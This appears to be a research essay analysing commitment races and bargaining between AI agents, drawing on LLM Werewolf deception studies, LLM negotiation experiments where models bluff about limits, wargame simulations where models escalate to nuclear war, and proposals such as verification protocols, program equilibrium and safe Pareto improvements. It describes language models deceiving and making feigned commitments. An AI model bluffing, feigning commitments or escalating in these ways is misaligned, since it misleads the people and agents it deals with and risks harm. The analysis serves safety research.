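The most direct evidence on detection comes from Werewolf, a party game in which a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players while everyone debates whom to expel. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games with eight AI players each but did not name the model. After each public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was deceptive and rated their suspicion from 0 to 1.

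Agarwal and colleagues report that observers judged 52% of statements correctly. The counts they publish give a slightly better figure:

| | Observer called it deceptive | Observer accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker had marked it deceptive | 702 | 526 |
| Speaker had marked it honest | 213 | 270 |

By these counts, observers were right 57% of the time. They caught 57% of the deceptive statements but also called 44% of the honest ones deceptive. Because the speakers had marked most statements as deceptive, an observer that called every statement deceptive would have been right 72% of the time.

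Their suspicion ratings were no better as probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The four roles in the game scored from 0.26 to 0.29. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and always answering 72% would have scored about 0.20. Agarwal and colleagues call the ratings underconfident because suspicion hovered around 50% while most statements were deceptive. This is closer to the credulous error than to the dismissive one.

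With a check this weak, a counterpart in the worked example would reject 44% of real commitments and accept 43% of feigned ones. If 20% of claimants are bound, a pass would raise the probability that a claimant is bound to about 25%, and a fail would lower it to about 16%. Neither change would cross the threshold of 40% at c = 0 or 1.9% at c = −100. A counterpart that understood how weak the check was would therefore ignore it, while one that trusted every result would make both mistakes described at the start of this section.

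This evidence has serious weaknesses. The speakers' own labels were used as the ground truth, and ordinary villagers, who have little reason to lie, marked 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive. Many had probably just withheld information. The paper's claim that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns is also inconsistent with its own tables. The game also differs greatly from a self-binding test, because players lie about who they are, not about whether they can retreat.

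More encouragingly, average suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed roughly flat. Repeated contact gave observers some ability to identify liars, although the werewolves still won 70 of the 100 games.

People are not much better at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of lie-detection experiments found that people distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 1997 review by DePaulo and colleagues found that people's confidence in such judgements was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Those studies mostly concern strangers judging short statements, so AI agents that can inspect records or code might do better. But the findings suggest that an agent trained on human judgements wouldn't necessarily learn when to trust its own.

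### Whether agents act on claims they can't check

An agent may refuse a bluff it believes or give way to one it doubts. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied both belief and behaviour. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B) bargained against copies of themselves over the prices of ten cheap household goods. Each model played 320 times, with up to six rounds of simultaneous offers and messages each time. Buyer and seller each had their own limit price, and the experimenters varied which side knew the other's.

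GPT-5.2 then rated the conversations for honesty and credulity, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Agents that knew both limits scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on honesty, where 1 meant misleading while remaining technically truthful and 2 meant withholding information without lying. Agents that didn't know the other's limit scored between 2.2 and 2.7 on credulity, where 2 meant weighing the other side's claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them.

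Misleading agents didn't profit from trusting ones. The side that didn't know the other's limit won between 58% and 70% of the available gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that it opened with an ambitious price and the better-informed side moved towards it. Cosentino and colleagues likewise found that opening offers shape deals between language models more than inferences about the other side do. The false claims didn't move the price, even though the agents hearing them sounded fairly trusting. A judge should therefore give more weight to whether a counterpart yields after a claim than to what it says it believes.

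When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximise its own gain as a seller, its honesty rating fell by up to 0.72 points. In one case the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers traded at a loss. Models trained as buyers became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit, a result that recurred across about ten training runs. Commercial pressure could therefore produce agents that bluff more without getting better at spotting bluffs.

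The limits in this experiment were real, but the agents could go beyond them, and some did. A false statement about a limit is only partly like a feigned commitment, because the speaker claims that a lower price would hurt it, not that it has made a lower price impossible. The sums were also tiny. At least 97.5% of the negotiations in every condition ended in a deal, so the experiment provides very little evidence about what happens when a refusal leads to conflict.

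*Who Should Know What?* (2026) gives an example of a bluff that ended without a deal. A GPT-5.1 buyer offered 26 for an item, and the Claude Sonnet 5 seller falsely replied that this was below its cost of production. The price would have given the seller a gain of 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, but the seller rejected it, and they reached no deal. Unlike the bluffers in the worked example, this seller kept to its false claim until the talks were over, so the result was the same as if it had been bound. A single conversation chosen as an illustration can't show how common this is, and the high deal rates above suggest that it is unusual.

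### When both sides expect the other to give way

Overconfidence is most dangerous when both agents have it. Scholars of war call this mutual optimism, an idea associated with the historian Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973). On this view, countries fight because each expects to gain more from fighting than from any settlement the other would accept.

Suppose that conflict over the 10 units is now a contest in which the winner takes everything and each side also loses 2. If each agent thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 8 − 2 = 6 from fighting. They would need 12 between them to settle, so no division of the 10 satisfies both. If their estimates added up to 100%, they would expect only 6 combined from fighting, and many divisions would be better for both. Settlement becomes impossible once the estimates add up to more than 140%.

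The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such estimates might persist. Each side has private knowledge of its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) places experiments with language models in this tradition, in which scholars also attribute war to commitment problems and the balance of power. In a commitment race, the key estimate is the chance that the other agent is bound. Two agents will hold out against each other if each puts that chance below its belief threshold, even when both are wrong.

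Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay objected in 2007 that a rational agent should become less confident of winning when it sees that its opponent also wants to fight. Suppose that each agent's private assessment of who would win is right 80% of the time. An agent with a favourable assessment starts out 80% confident. Once it learns that its opponent's assessment equally favours the opponent, the two cancel out and its confidence falls to 50%. Fighting is then worth 3 and an even split is worth 5, so both prefer to settle.

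This argument holds only if each agent gives the other's judgement its proper weight. Suppose each agent believes its own assessment is right 95% of the time and the other's only 60%, although both are 80% accurate. Each then treats the other's willingness to fight as a mistake and learns almost nothing from it. After learning that the other is optimistic, each remains about 93% confident and expects 7.3 from fighting.

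Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar made a different reply in 2011, arguing that Fey and Ramsay's result depends on letting either side secure peace on its own. If one side can start a war alone, the other may not get the chance to act on what it has learned. The same applies to an agent that binds itself before seeing how its rival responds.

*AI Arms and Influence* gives some evidence of how language models handle this kind of inference. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash forecast each other's moves on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000. Their forecasts were fairly accurate, with average errors of 85, 97 and 149 points, but they made some of their worst errors as a deadline approached. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out, and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which the simulation's rule for random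 accidents then turned into all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 made the kind of mistake that weakens Fey and Ramsay's argument. It attributed Claude's habit of going beyond its signals to poor self-control, but Claude had described the habit in its private reasoning as deliberate. In one game, Claude wrote that its analytical approach might make it overconfident, then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat in the same turn. An agent's admission that it may be overconfident is therefore weak evidence that it will act more cautiously.

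No model chose even a minor concession in any of the 21 games. These simulations can't show how often bound agents would collide, but they don't support the assumption that a capable agent will give way when its opponent appears determined.

Whether agents learn from repeated contact may depend on which models are interacting. Shi and colleagues tested mixed groups of models in *When Agents Lie* and found that Claude and GPT-5.2 at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both announced their real orders, and their trust in each other had risen. Llama behaved as if announcements were binding. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 units a round while they earned 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds even though every agent saw the results after each one. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

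Two copies of one model might learn from each other more easily than unrelated agents would, since each can work out that the other reached its optimistic conclusion in the same way. But if the check they share tends to miss real commitments, both copies will wrongly dismiss them, and their agreement won't help either one notice the mistake.

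## Check whether agents bind themselves before anyone can look

So far we have assumed that the counterpart has some way to check a commitment, reliable or not, by the time it must respond. But an agent may have to decide whether to bind itself before any check exists. If it expects one later, it can keep a signed record of the change it made to itself, or a sealed copy of its weights that a rival could examine next year with better tools. The commitment may therefore be worth making even though nobody can verify it yet.

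Suppose the claimant in the worked example binds itself to a demand for 7, and a perfect check might arrive before the counterpart must answer. The counterpart yields if the check arrives and otherwise ignores the claim, leaving the claimant with c. This is the same gamble as binding against counterparts that might not be looking, so the same cutoffs apply. The claimant must be about 71% sure that the check will come in time if c is 0, 93% if c is −20, and 98% if c is −100.

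An agent could avoid the gamble by waiting for the check, but a rival may bind itself in the meantime, and then the agent that waited gets 3. Each agent binds itself 20% of the time, and 10.4% of encounters end in conflict, if both agents can bind themselves, c is 0, and the check arrives in time in 80% of encounters. A check that always arrives but errs 20% of the time gave the same figures when agents bound themselves often.

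*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies promises that are verifiable afterwards, because anyone who watches the game can see whether a player broke them. Such a check always comes too late to help a counterpart choose between yielding and refusing, though it may inform the next counterpart. It also can't distinguish an agent that was bound from one that kept its word without being bound.

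### Two AIs that each demand 60%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives an example in which verification works perfectly but still fails to prevent a conflict. Two AIs can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each can verify the other's policy only some time after it is locked in. Each may therefore lock in its demand before seeing that the other has done the same.

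The two successors each demand 6 of the 10 units. Their demands total 12, so each side gets c. This happens because each AI learned the truth too late to act on it.

How often this happens depends on how long verification takes compared with how far apart the two AIs act. Suppose each AI picks a random moment in the next 30 days to lock in its demand, unless it has already seen the other do so. If verification takes one day, their commitments collide about 7% of the time. If both pick a moment in the next three days instead, they collide 56% of the time, and if both act within one day, they always collide. Faster verification therefore helps only if the race doesn't speed up by as much.

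DiGiovanni argues in a footnote that adding an escape clause to the commitments may not help. Each AI could demand 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment, but each might expect the other to exploit the clause by making high demands, and so prefer an unconditional commitment.

The payoffs show why. Suppose that two AIs with escape clauses both back down and split the resource evenly:

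| | Other's demand is unconditional | Other has an escape clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional demand for 6** | c | 6 |
| **Demand for 6 with an escape clause** | 4 | 5 |

This is the original race with "escape clause" in place of "wait". With c at 0, each AI makes an unconditional demand 20% of the time and 4% of encounters end in conflict, the same as when escape clauses weren't available. An AI known to back down from any incompatible demand is also vulnerable to larger ones, so a rival could demand 9 and leave it with 1.

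An escape clause encourages a rival to demand more only if the rival can see it. An AI that claims an unconditional commitment while hiding its escape clause is making a feigned commitment, and its rival can't count on it to back down. When c is 0, the rival gains by unconditionally demanding 6 only if it is more than 83% sure that the other AI will back down. When c is −100, it must be more than 99% sure. Opacity therefore makes an escape clause safer to have, but it doesn't help if the rival can read the clause before choosing its own demand or is already bound.

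### Agents that can predict each other

At the opposite extreme, agents don't have to wait for a check because each can predict what the other will do. One agent might simulate another by running a copy of it, or a close enough model of its reasoning, and watching how it responds to a refusal. Kokotajlo holds that bluffing is impossible in this setting. Others observe an agent's thinking and base their decisions on it, so they can see a plan to back down as clearly as the claim it contradicts.

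Simulation therefore has the same effect as perfect verification. A bluffer gets 5 and a bound agent gets 7, so bluffers lose the advantage they had in the five-step argument.

One reply is that an agent can decline to simulate, like the blindfolded drivers. The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* based its abandoned first argument on this idea.

The post describes a hypothetical peaceful civilisation in 2050 that has an aligned superintelligence and runs simulations of how history might have gone. In half of them, an AI that cares only about paperclips has taken over. This AI knows that some civilisations will simulate it, and it threatens to simulate and torture the people watching unless they make paperclips. They inspect its code, find that it would carry out the threat, and give in. According to the post, before running any simulation they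 should have bound themselves never to concede and to retaliate with half as much harm as anyone did to them.

That leaves the case in which both sides bind themselves first and their threats collide. The post argues that agents have plenty of time to choose a reasonable commitment because they face only two deadlines. An agent must commit before it reads the others' commitments by simulating them, and before it has spent so much computation on the decision that the others can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent, so superintelligent agents could think carefully and choose demands close to a fair split before looking at the others' commitments.

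The author withdrew much of this within days. In a note dated 13 April 2025, they wrote that the solution depends on both sides finalising a commitment without accidentally imagining each other accurately enough to be influenced, but still gave it a 75% chance of working. On 16 April they reported a potentially fatal flaw, which left only the graded punishment described in the first section.

The flaw concerns what the post calls rocks with ultimatums, agents so simple and rigid that nobody can negotiate with them. An agent that otherwise refuses threats could make an exception and yield to any rock that became one without knowing about the exception. The agent would then do better against rocks, and nobody who knew about the exception would gain a reason to become one. But an agent that became a rock without knowing about it would win, so binding oneself early and without thinking may be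 the winning strategy.

Rocks correspond to the stubborn agents of the worked example, so we can estimate how tempting it is to make an exception and yield to them. Suppose that 2% of counterparts are rocks that demand 7 and the rest accept an even split. If c is 0, an agent gets 4.9 on average by refusing every rock and 4.96 by yielding to them, so the exception is worth making unless it raises the share of rocks above 5%. If c is −100, an agent that refuses gets only 2.9 on average. The exception would then be better even if it turned every counterpart into a rock, because an agent that yields always gets at least 3.

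A reader of the post objected that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If agents disguised themselves as natural rocks, others would learn to suspect all rocks and refuse them, so the disguise would fail. The author conceded that this account might be more correct than the original, and became less certain that races end fairly.

Applying the exception also requires a harder check than any considered so far. A counterpart may be able to confirm from a rock's code that the rock won't move, but it must also know when the rock became rigid and what its maker knew then. If it can't find out, it has to treat all rocks alike, and so either risk conflict with the natural ones or reward agents that imitate them.

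### Refusing unfair demands whatever others have done

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that commitment races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who appears committed. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, he proposed accepting an unfair demand just rarely enough that the rival doesn't gain by making it, however early the rival bound itself. Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases well, but he wasn't confident that the AIs people build will be like that.

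DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls this rule the Fair Policy and argues that it solves the problem only if either almost all capable agents adopt the policy or an agent's counterparts choose their demands in response to that agent's policy.

DiGiovanni doubts that almost all agents will adopt it. Agents may face high-stakes bargaining before they are especially capable. Even agents that accept the same theory of rational choice can model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other. The best bargaining method also depends on whom an agent meets, so agents with different histories may settle on different methods.

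The assumption that counterparts will respond is doubtful for a simpler reason. An agent that follows the Fair Policy refuses to let others' commitments shape its own because it doesn't want to be exploited, and its counterpart may reason in the same way. If the counterpart believes in advance that most agents give in to unconditional demands, it may bind itself to a high demand without consulting the agent's policy. The agent's refusal then comes too late to deter that demand.

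With the worked figures, a counterpart bound to 7 that never responds to the refusal gives these results:

| Conflict payoff c | Fair Policy yields just under | Conflict | Fair Policy agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% of the time | 29% | 2.1 |
| −20 | 93% of the time | 7% | 1.3 |
| −100 | 98% of the time | 2% | 1.1 |

An agent that always yielded would get 3 against the same counterpart, so refusing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.9 to 1.9 units without changing the counterpart's behaviour.

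Yudkowsky's rule can still be the better policy. Suppose the other counterparts respond by asking for 5 from an agent known to follow the rule and 7 from one known to yield. With c at 0, the rule then beats always yielding unless more than about 70% of counterparts are unresponsive. With c at −100, the threshold is about 51%. DiGiovanni's objection therefore gives an agent little reason to abandon the rule, but it shows that the rule won't prevent every conflict. The rule also works only on agents that know about it. In a discussion below the post, DiGiovanni doubts that competition would favour fair demands when a harder demand looks better in advance and the other side won't see an agent's fairness before committing.

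DiGiovanni makes a related point about "updateless" agents, which act on the policy that would have looked best before they learned certain facts. They can therefore ignore information that would weaken their bargaining position. This may save them from commitments that are merely ill-considered. But if two such agents ignore each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. Even a perfect, immediate check won't prevent a collision if both agents have decided to ignore the result.

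Yudkowsky has also proposed a way to limit the damage when agents disagree about what is fair. Each agent opens with the division it thinks fair, then makes a series of offers that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until the two sides' offers meet. Suppose each agent thinks it deserves 6 of the 10 units, and the other side loses 0.1 units for every unit it gives up. They meet at about 3.8 each, which wastes almost a quarter of the resource but is much better than a conflict. An agent that exaggerated by opening at 7 against the same opponent would get about 3.7, slightly less than if it had opened at 6.

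DiGiovanni replies that an AI might not want to join, because it may be confident that its rival would back down without the procedure and may expect the rival to demand more once the worst outcome is ruled out. The rival could promise to make the same demand either way. But verifying that promise would require knowing what the rival would have demanded without the procedure, which nobody can observe directly.

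### The Boomerang protocol

If the damage comes from agents binding themselves before they can look at each other, a protocol could leave them free to change course until they have looked. *Boomerang*, written during a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposes such a protocol. The name refers to the game of Chicken, in which a driver can commit by throwing out the steering wheel. In this version, the wheel flies back once and the driver may catch it.

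Agents make their commitments through a shared infrastructure, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body. It must record when each commitment was published, and committing through it must be easier, cheaper or more credible than committing elsewhere. The basic protocol has three rules:

1. Every commitment has a tentative period of fixed length and becomes binding only at its end, the freeze time. An agent can't shorten the period, because agents would then race to end it first.
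2. Until the freeze time, the agent can still cancel. Before that moment it submits its final decision as a hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a message but can't turn back into the message. It adds random characters so that nobody can find the decision by trying the likely answers. After the freeze time it reveals the decision, which must match the hash. Anyone who learns the decision earlier can cancel the commitment, so an agent that tells its rival gives the rival the power to undo it.
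3. An agent may make its decision depend on another commitment's outcome only if its own freeze time comes later.

One second after the start of the post's example, Alice publishes a commitment to drive straight. Bob hasn't yet seen it and publishes the same commitment a second later. Each commitment is tentative for a minute. Near the end of that minute, Bob submits a decision to cancel if Alice doesn't, and Alice submits a decision to keep hers. Alice's commitment becomes binding first, Bob's lapses, and they don't crash.

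With the worked example's figures, Alice would get 7 units and Bob 3. If each agent is equally likely to publish first, each expects 5 units, compared with 4.2 in the race with perfect verification and c = 0. The agents still race to publish, but the loser can now cancel instead of getting stuck. Bob could refuse to cancel, hoping Alice will back down, and the protocol relies on this being unattractive to him.

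An optional fourth rule lets the agents improve on a hasty result. The later agent may let the earlier one base its decision on a new commitment, and the earlier one may decline. For example, Bob could offer to stop his car, declare Alice the braver driver and pay her a small sum if she stops too. In the post's figures, he loses 1 instead of 20 and she gains 11 instead of 10.

Boomerang deliberately includes a tentative period during which nobody can prove that they will go through with a commitment, as in the five-step argument. Verification then comes in a fixed order, while the later agent is still free. In the 60% example, verification also comes late, but by then both successors are bound.

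Anyone can check the hash by recomputing it once the agent reveals the decision, but checking the order of publication requires a trusted verifier. Alice wins by one second, so whoever controls the clock decides who gets 7. The infrastructure must also cancel commitments when a decision leaks and enforce the rest. A blockchain can do this for assets it holds, but it can't make an AI carry out a threat elsewhere or stop it from doing so.

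The protocol's description lists an unsolved loophole. An agent could announce its decision and pay a reliable proxy to add the random characters and submit the hash. The proxy's reputation would make the commitment credible early, but nobody else could use the announcement to cancel it.

A commenter objected that the first mover would rather commit irrevocably outside the protocol. One reply was that the first mover gives up nothing by using the protocol, since its commitment still binds before the other agent's. But the author agreed that committing elsewhere may be too easy, and that making the protocol the main channel "would require a crazy amount of cooperation". So the protocol is better suited to agents that already depend on a common platform than to rivals with no prior relationship.

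### A test for delayed checks

For a given pair of agents, a judge can ask two questions. Will binding become checkable within the life of the commitment, and before the counterpart has to answer? And do the agents expect it to? The answers can differ, and with c at 0 the result depends mostly on what the agents expect:

| | The check arrives in time | The check never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents expected it** | 16% conflict, each gets 4.2 on average | 64% conflict, each gets 1.8 on average |
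| **Agents did not expect it** | No conflict, each gets 5 | No conflict, each gets 5 |

The table assumes no stubborn agents and that a free agent refuses any claim it can't check. Agents that expect a check bind themselves 40% of the time. If the check never happens, every meeting that involves a bound agent ends in conflict. With c at −100, agents bind themselves much less often, but a missing check still raises the conflict rate from about 0.04% to 3.8% and lowers each agent's average payoff from 4.96 to about 1. A promised inspection system that never works can therefore be more dangerous than no system.

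To answer the first question, the judge should compare how long the commitment lasts with how soon someone could plausibly check it. How soon a check is possible depends on the available evidence as well as the tools. A later inspector can't recover a configuration that nobody recorded, but may be able to examine a signed log or a saved model.

Those records also help with the second question, because an agent that goes to the trouble of preserving proof of its own configuration probably expects someone to read it. What the agent says it expects is weaker evidence, since a bluffer gains by promising proof later. If the judge can estimate how likely the agents think a timely check is, the judge can compare that estimate with the cutoffs of 71%, 93% and 98% to see whether they have reason to bind themselves now.

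If two purchasing agents must agree on a price tonight and know that nobody will inspect their instructions before then, neither has reason to bind itself, and each can use the ordinary belief threshold to decide whether to refuse. But if two AIs fix their successors' bargaining instructions for ten years, keep auditable records, and expect inspection to become reliable within two years, a judge should treat them as already being in the race with perfect verification, even though neither can verify the other today.

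## Decide whether commitments should be made easier to verify

If nobody can tell a real commitment from a fake one, agents can't make credible promises either. A promise to keep the peace or deliver goods is also a commitment, so a counterpart that ignores every claim it can't check will ignore that promise too.

Suppose two agents have agreed to take 5 units each, but either can still try to seize more. If one seizes while the other keeps the deal, the seizer gets 7 and the other gets 0. If both seize, they destroy most of the resource and keep 2 each. Each agent gets more by seizing, whatever the other does (7 against 5, or 2 against 0), so both seize. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent would bind itself to the deal if the other did too, but neither can prove that it has, so each ends up with 3 units less than under the deal. In the race with perfect verification and c at 0, each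 agent lost only 0.8 units.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* how two players could cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Each player gives a shared computer a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Both players can therefore submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

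In the example, cooperating means keeping the deal and defecting means seizing. If both players submit the program, the two copies cooperate and each player gets 5. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 2, so neither player gains by switching.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs like this can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. In the commitment race that minimum is 3, because an agent can always yield. Readable programs can therefore sustain an even split, but they don't guarantee it, because they can also sustain a 7–3 split or the wasteful race that leaves each agent with 4.2 on average.

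The method relies on the same computer comparing the programs and running them. Without such a computer, an agent can show the matching program but run one that always seizes. It gets 7 if the other agent is honest, so both agents have the same reason to cheat, and both end up with 2. Even in Tennenholtz's model, the computer only picks the moves and need not carry them out, so a real agent might ignore an instruction to cooperate.

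A check on which code an agent is really running doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose each program cooperates only if the other agent passes the check, and the check wrongly fails an honest agent, or wrongly passes a cheat, with probability e. Two honest agents each get 5 − 3e on average, because they sometimes distrust each other by mistake. A cheat facing an honest agent gets 2 + 5e on average. Honesty does better as long as e is below 37.5%.

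Threats need a better check than that. The next table sets the cutoff for promises beside the earlier one for binding to a demand for 7, assuming that an agent whose partner betrays it suffers as badly as one in a conflict:

| Payoff from conflict or betrayal | Binding to a threat pays if the check errs less than | Keeping a promise pays if the check errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 37.5% |
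| −20 | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| −100 | 1.8% | 2.9% |

Each row has a range of error rates at which a check supports promises but gives nobody a reason to race. The range is narrow when the stakes are high, and it depends on the figures used. If the demand and the gain from seizing are both 9 units, the order reverses at −100, where threats still work with a check that errs up to 3.5% of the time but promises work only up to 2.9%. So choosing the right level of accuracy isn't always enough to make checks favour promises.

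### Showing private information on conditions

Agents may also fail to reach a deal because each has private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program equilibrium to this case. Each agent submits a device that chooses an action and decides whether to reveal the agent's private information, and both choices can depend on the other agents' devices.

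They illustrate the problem with two countries on the brink of war over territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10 units, fighting lowers each country's payoff by 1, and Country 2 would win 80% of the time if its army is strong but 40% if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong. It could offer 7 units, which Country 2 would accept either way, and keep 3. But it does better on average by offering 3 and keeping 7, even though a strong Country 2 would then fight, so war breaks out 20% of the time.

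A strong Country 2 could let inspectors in and settle for 8 units, which would be better for both countries than war. But the inspectors would find a weak point in its defences. If Country 1 then attacked that point and Country 2 lost 3 units, Country 2 would end up with 5, less than the 7 it expects from war. So it keeps the inspectors out.

A conditional device solves this by opening the gates only if Country 1's device accepts the 8–2 split and leaves the weak point alone. If Country 1 submits anything else, it learns nothing, and Country 2 takes whatever action most limits Country 1's payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain every efficient outcome that leaves each agent at least as well off as under this punishment. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would help one agent without hurting another.

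The proof assumes that agents can't disclose false information and that their commitment devices bind them. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack these abilities. Like Tennenholtz's theorem, the result allows many worse outcomes.

### Wars that neither side wants

Agents can lose a lot when they can't credibly promise peace. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that because war is destructive, some settlement always exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to reach it because of private information, for example when both are too optimistic about winning, or because neither can be trusted to keep it. The trust problem can remain even if both know everything relevant about each other.

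He compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can't rely on future dealings to keep each other honest, because the one who is shot won't be around for them, so they need a sheriff.

Between states, the equivalent is a large advantage from striking first. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins the 10 units 80% of the time, and that war lowers each side's payoff by 2. Each side expects 6 from attacking first, so it will keep a peaceful deal only if it gets at least 6. Together they would need 12 units, but there are only 10. The sum is the same as in the mutual optimism example, but here neither side is mistaken. If a first strike won only 60% of the time, each side would need 4, and both would keep an even split.

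Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal. He thinks they more commonly narrow the range of possible deals and make other causes of war worse. He considers preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can, more important.

Suppose two states divide 10 units in each of two periods, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. The declining state would win 80% of the time now but only 20% later, and war lowers each side's payoff by 2. If the declining state fights now, it expects 14 units (80% of 20, minus 2). If it waits, it can get at most 10 now and will get nothing later, because fighting would then be worth nothing to it (20% of 10, minus 2). So it attacks. Both states would have preferred to give the declining state 7.5 units in each period, which would have left it with 15 instead of 14 and the rising state with 5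 instead of 2. But the rising state can't bind itself to keep paying once it is strong.

Fearon adds that the declining state has a similar commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later instead of accepting worse terms, its bargaining position wouldn't weaken and it would have no need to attack now. A credible threat could therefore prevent this war, just as a credible promise could, so it is hard to say that society should want only promises to be verifiable.

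Leskelä (2020), in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, expects similar trouble among AI systems if no authority can enforce rules on all of them. Besides fighting wars, they would waste resources on arms races and on monitoring one another. Reputation offers limited help, because an agent can be honest while the stakes are low and then cheat when they are high. A commenter on the post replied that if low-stakes honesty proves so little, fewer agents will bother to fake it, and it will become better evidence again. That would help agents that expect many small dealings with one another, but not the gunslingers.

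### Who wants to be shown the proof

The case for partial verifiability rests largely on the observation in Leskelä's post that proving a commitment usually takes some work from the other side, such as inspecting code or agreeing on a trusted verifier. A trading partner will do that work because it gains from the trade, but the target of a threat has no reason to help make the threat believable. Leskelä compares the threatener to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages.

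If this is right, progress in verification would help promises more than threats, even if nobody planned it that way. But a target that already faces a demand may still have a strong reason to inspect the claimant. When 2% of claimants are stubborn and c is −100, a target that can't check has to yield to everyone and gets 3 units. With a perfect check, it could yield only to the stubborn claimants and expect 4.96 units.

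Inspection can hurt the counterpart because claimants that expect it bind themselves, pass, and leave the counterpart with 3. If the counterpart is known never to inspect, it does much better when c is 0, because it can refuse every demand and expect 4.9. When c is −100, it still gets only 3, since it has to yield anyway. Counterparts have good reason to withhold cooperation with verification when conflict is mild, but much less reason when conflict would be catastrophic and stubborn agents aren't extremely rare.

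A target can also receive evidence of a commitment without asking for it. A threatener might publish its code, or a partner that inspected the code for a trade might report what else it found. For example, a buyer that runs a copy of a seller's agent to see whether it delivers on time can also learn whether it ever lowers its price.

Leskelä allows an exception for what she calls "dumber mechanisms", automatic devices simple enough for outsiders to understand. Her example is the nuclear control system that the Soviet Union presumably built during the Cold War, which could trigger retaliation from sensor readings with very little human involvement. Such a device suits a threat to destroy something, because it needs only a trigger and a weapon, but it can't easily represent a trade contract, which may depend on quality, changing circumstances or good faith.

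Simple devices can support simple promises too. For example, two agents could each lock up a deposit that it forfeits if it attacks. But this exception is serious, because it covers the crudest and most destructive threats. Such devices also go wrong when their makers fail to foresee some detail. Leskelä notes that unusual weather, for example, has led to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. The Soviet system also did little to deter anyone, because its makers hardly mentioned it to outsiders.

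### Making conflict less destructive

Agents that can't agree on how to divide a resource may still agree on how to fight over it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents keep their demands but change what happens when those demands are incompatible.

DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and the second will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. Each could add a clause proposing that, if both have such a clause and their demands clash, they compete for control without doomsday devices. Neither concedes anything in the negotiation by adding the clause, and if the negotiation fails, both are better off than they would be without the clauses. In another version, they simulate the war and accept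 the result instead of fighting.

In the worked example with c at −100, each agent's expected payoff is 4.96 units. If both adopt a clause that turns any clash into a contest worth 0 to each, and still bind as rarely as before, it rises to 4.998. The gain is small because clashes were already rare. If both had misjudged the danger and were binding 40% of the time, the clause would raise each agent's expected payoff from −11.8 to 4.2.

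But the agents may become less cautious once the clause makes conflict milder, and each would then expect only 4.2 from the race. DiGiovanni therefore asks that agents make the same demands they would have made if the counterpart had not joined. Some researchers want a stricter condition, that agents make the demands they would have chosen if they had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't join. An agent could meet the first condition by demanding 60% of everyone, but fail the stricter one because it would have demanded only 50% without the hope of a milder conflict. Whether the stricter condition is necessary is an open question.

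Because of these conditions, safe Pareto improvements require a counterpart to verify what an agent would have demanded in a situation that never happened, which is harder than checking whether the agent is bound. If the counterpart can't verify this, the agent could agree to the milder conflict and quietly demand more.

Surrogate goals may need less verification. An agent gives its successor a goal the agent doesn't otherwise care about, such as preserving a worthless file, and makes the successor care about it slightly more than about its real goal. A threatener then prefers to threaten the file if that threat is a little easier to carry out, and carrying it out destroys nothing of real value. DiGiovanni suggests that a counterpart might need to verify only that the agent changed its goals and handed over control, but treats this as unproven. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if the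 agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments.

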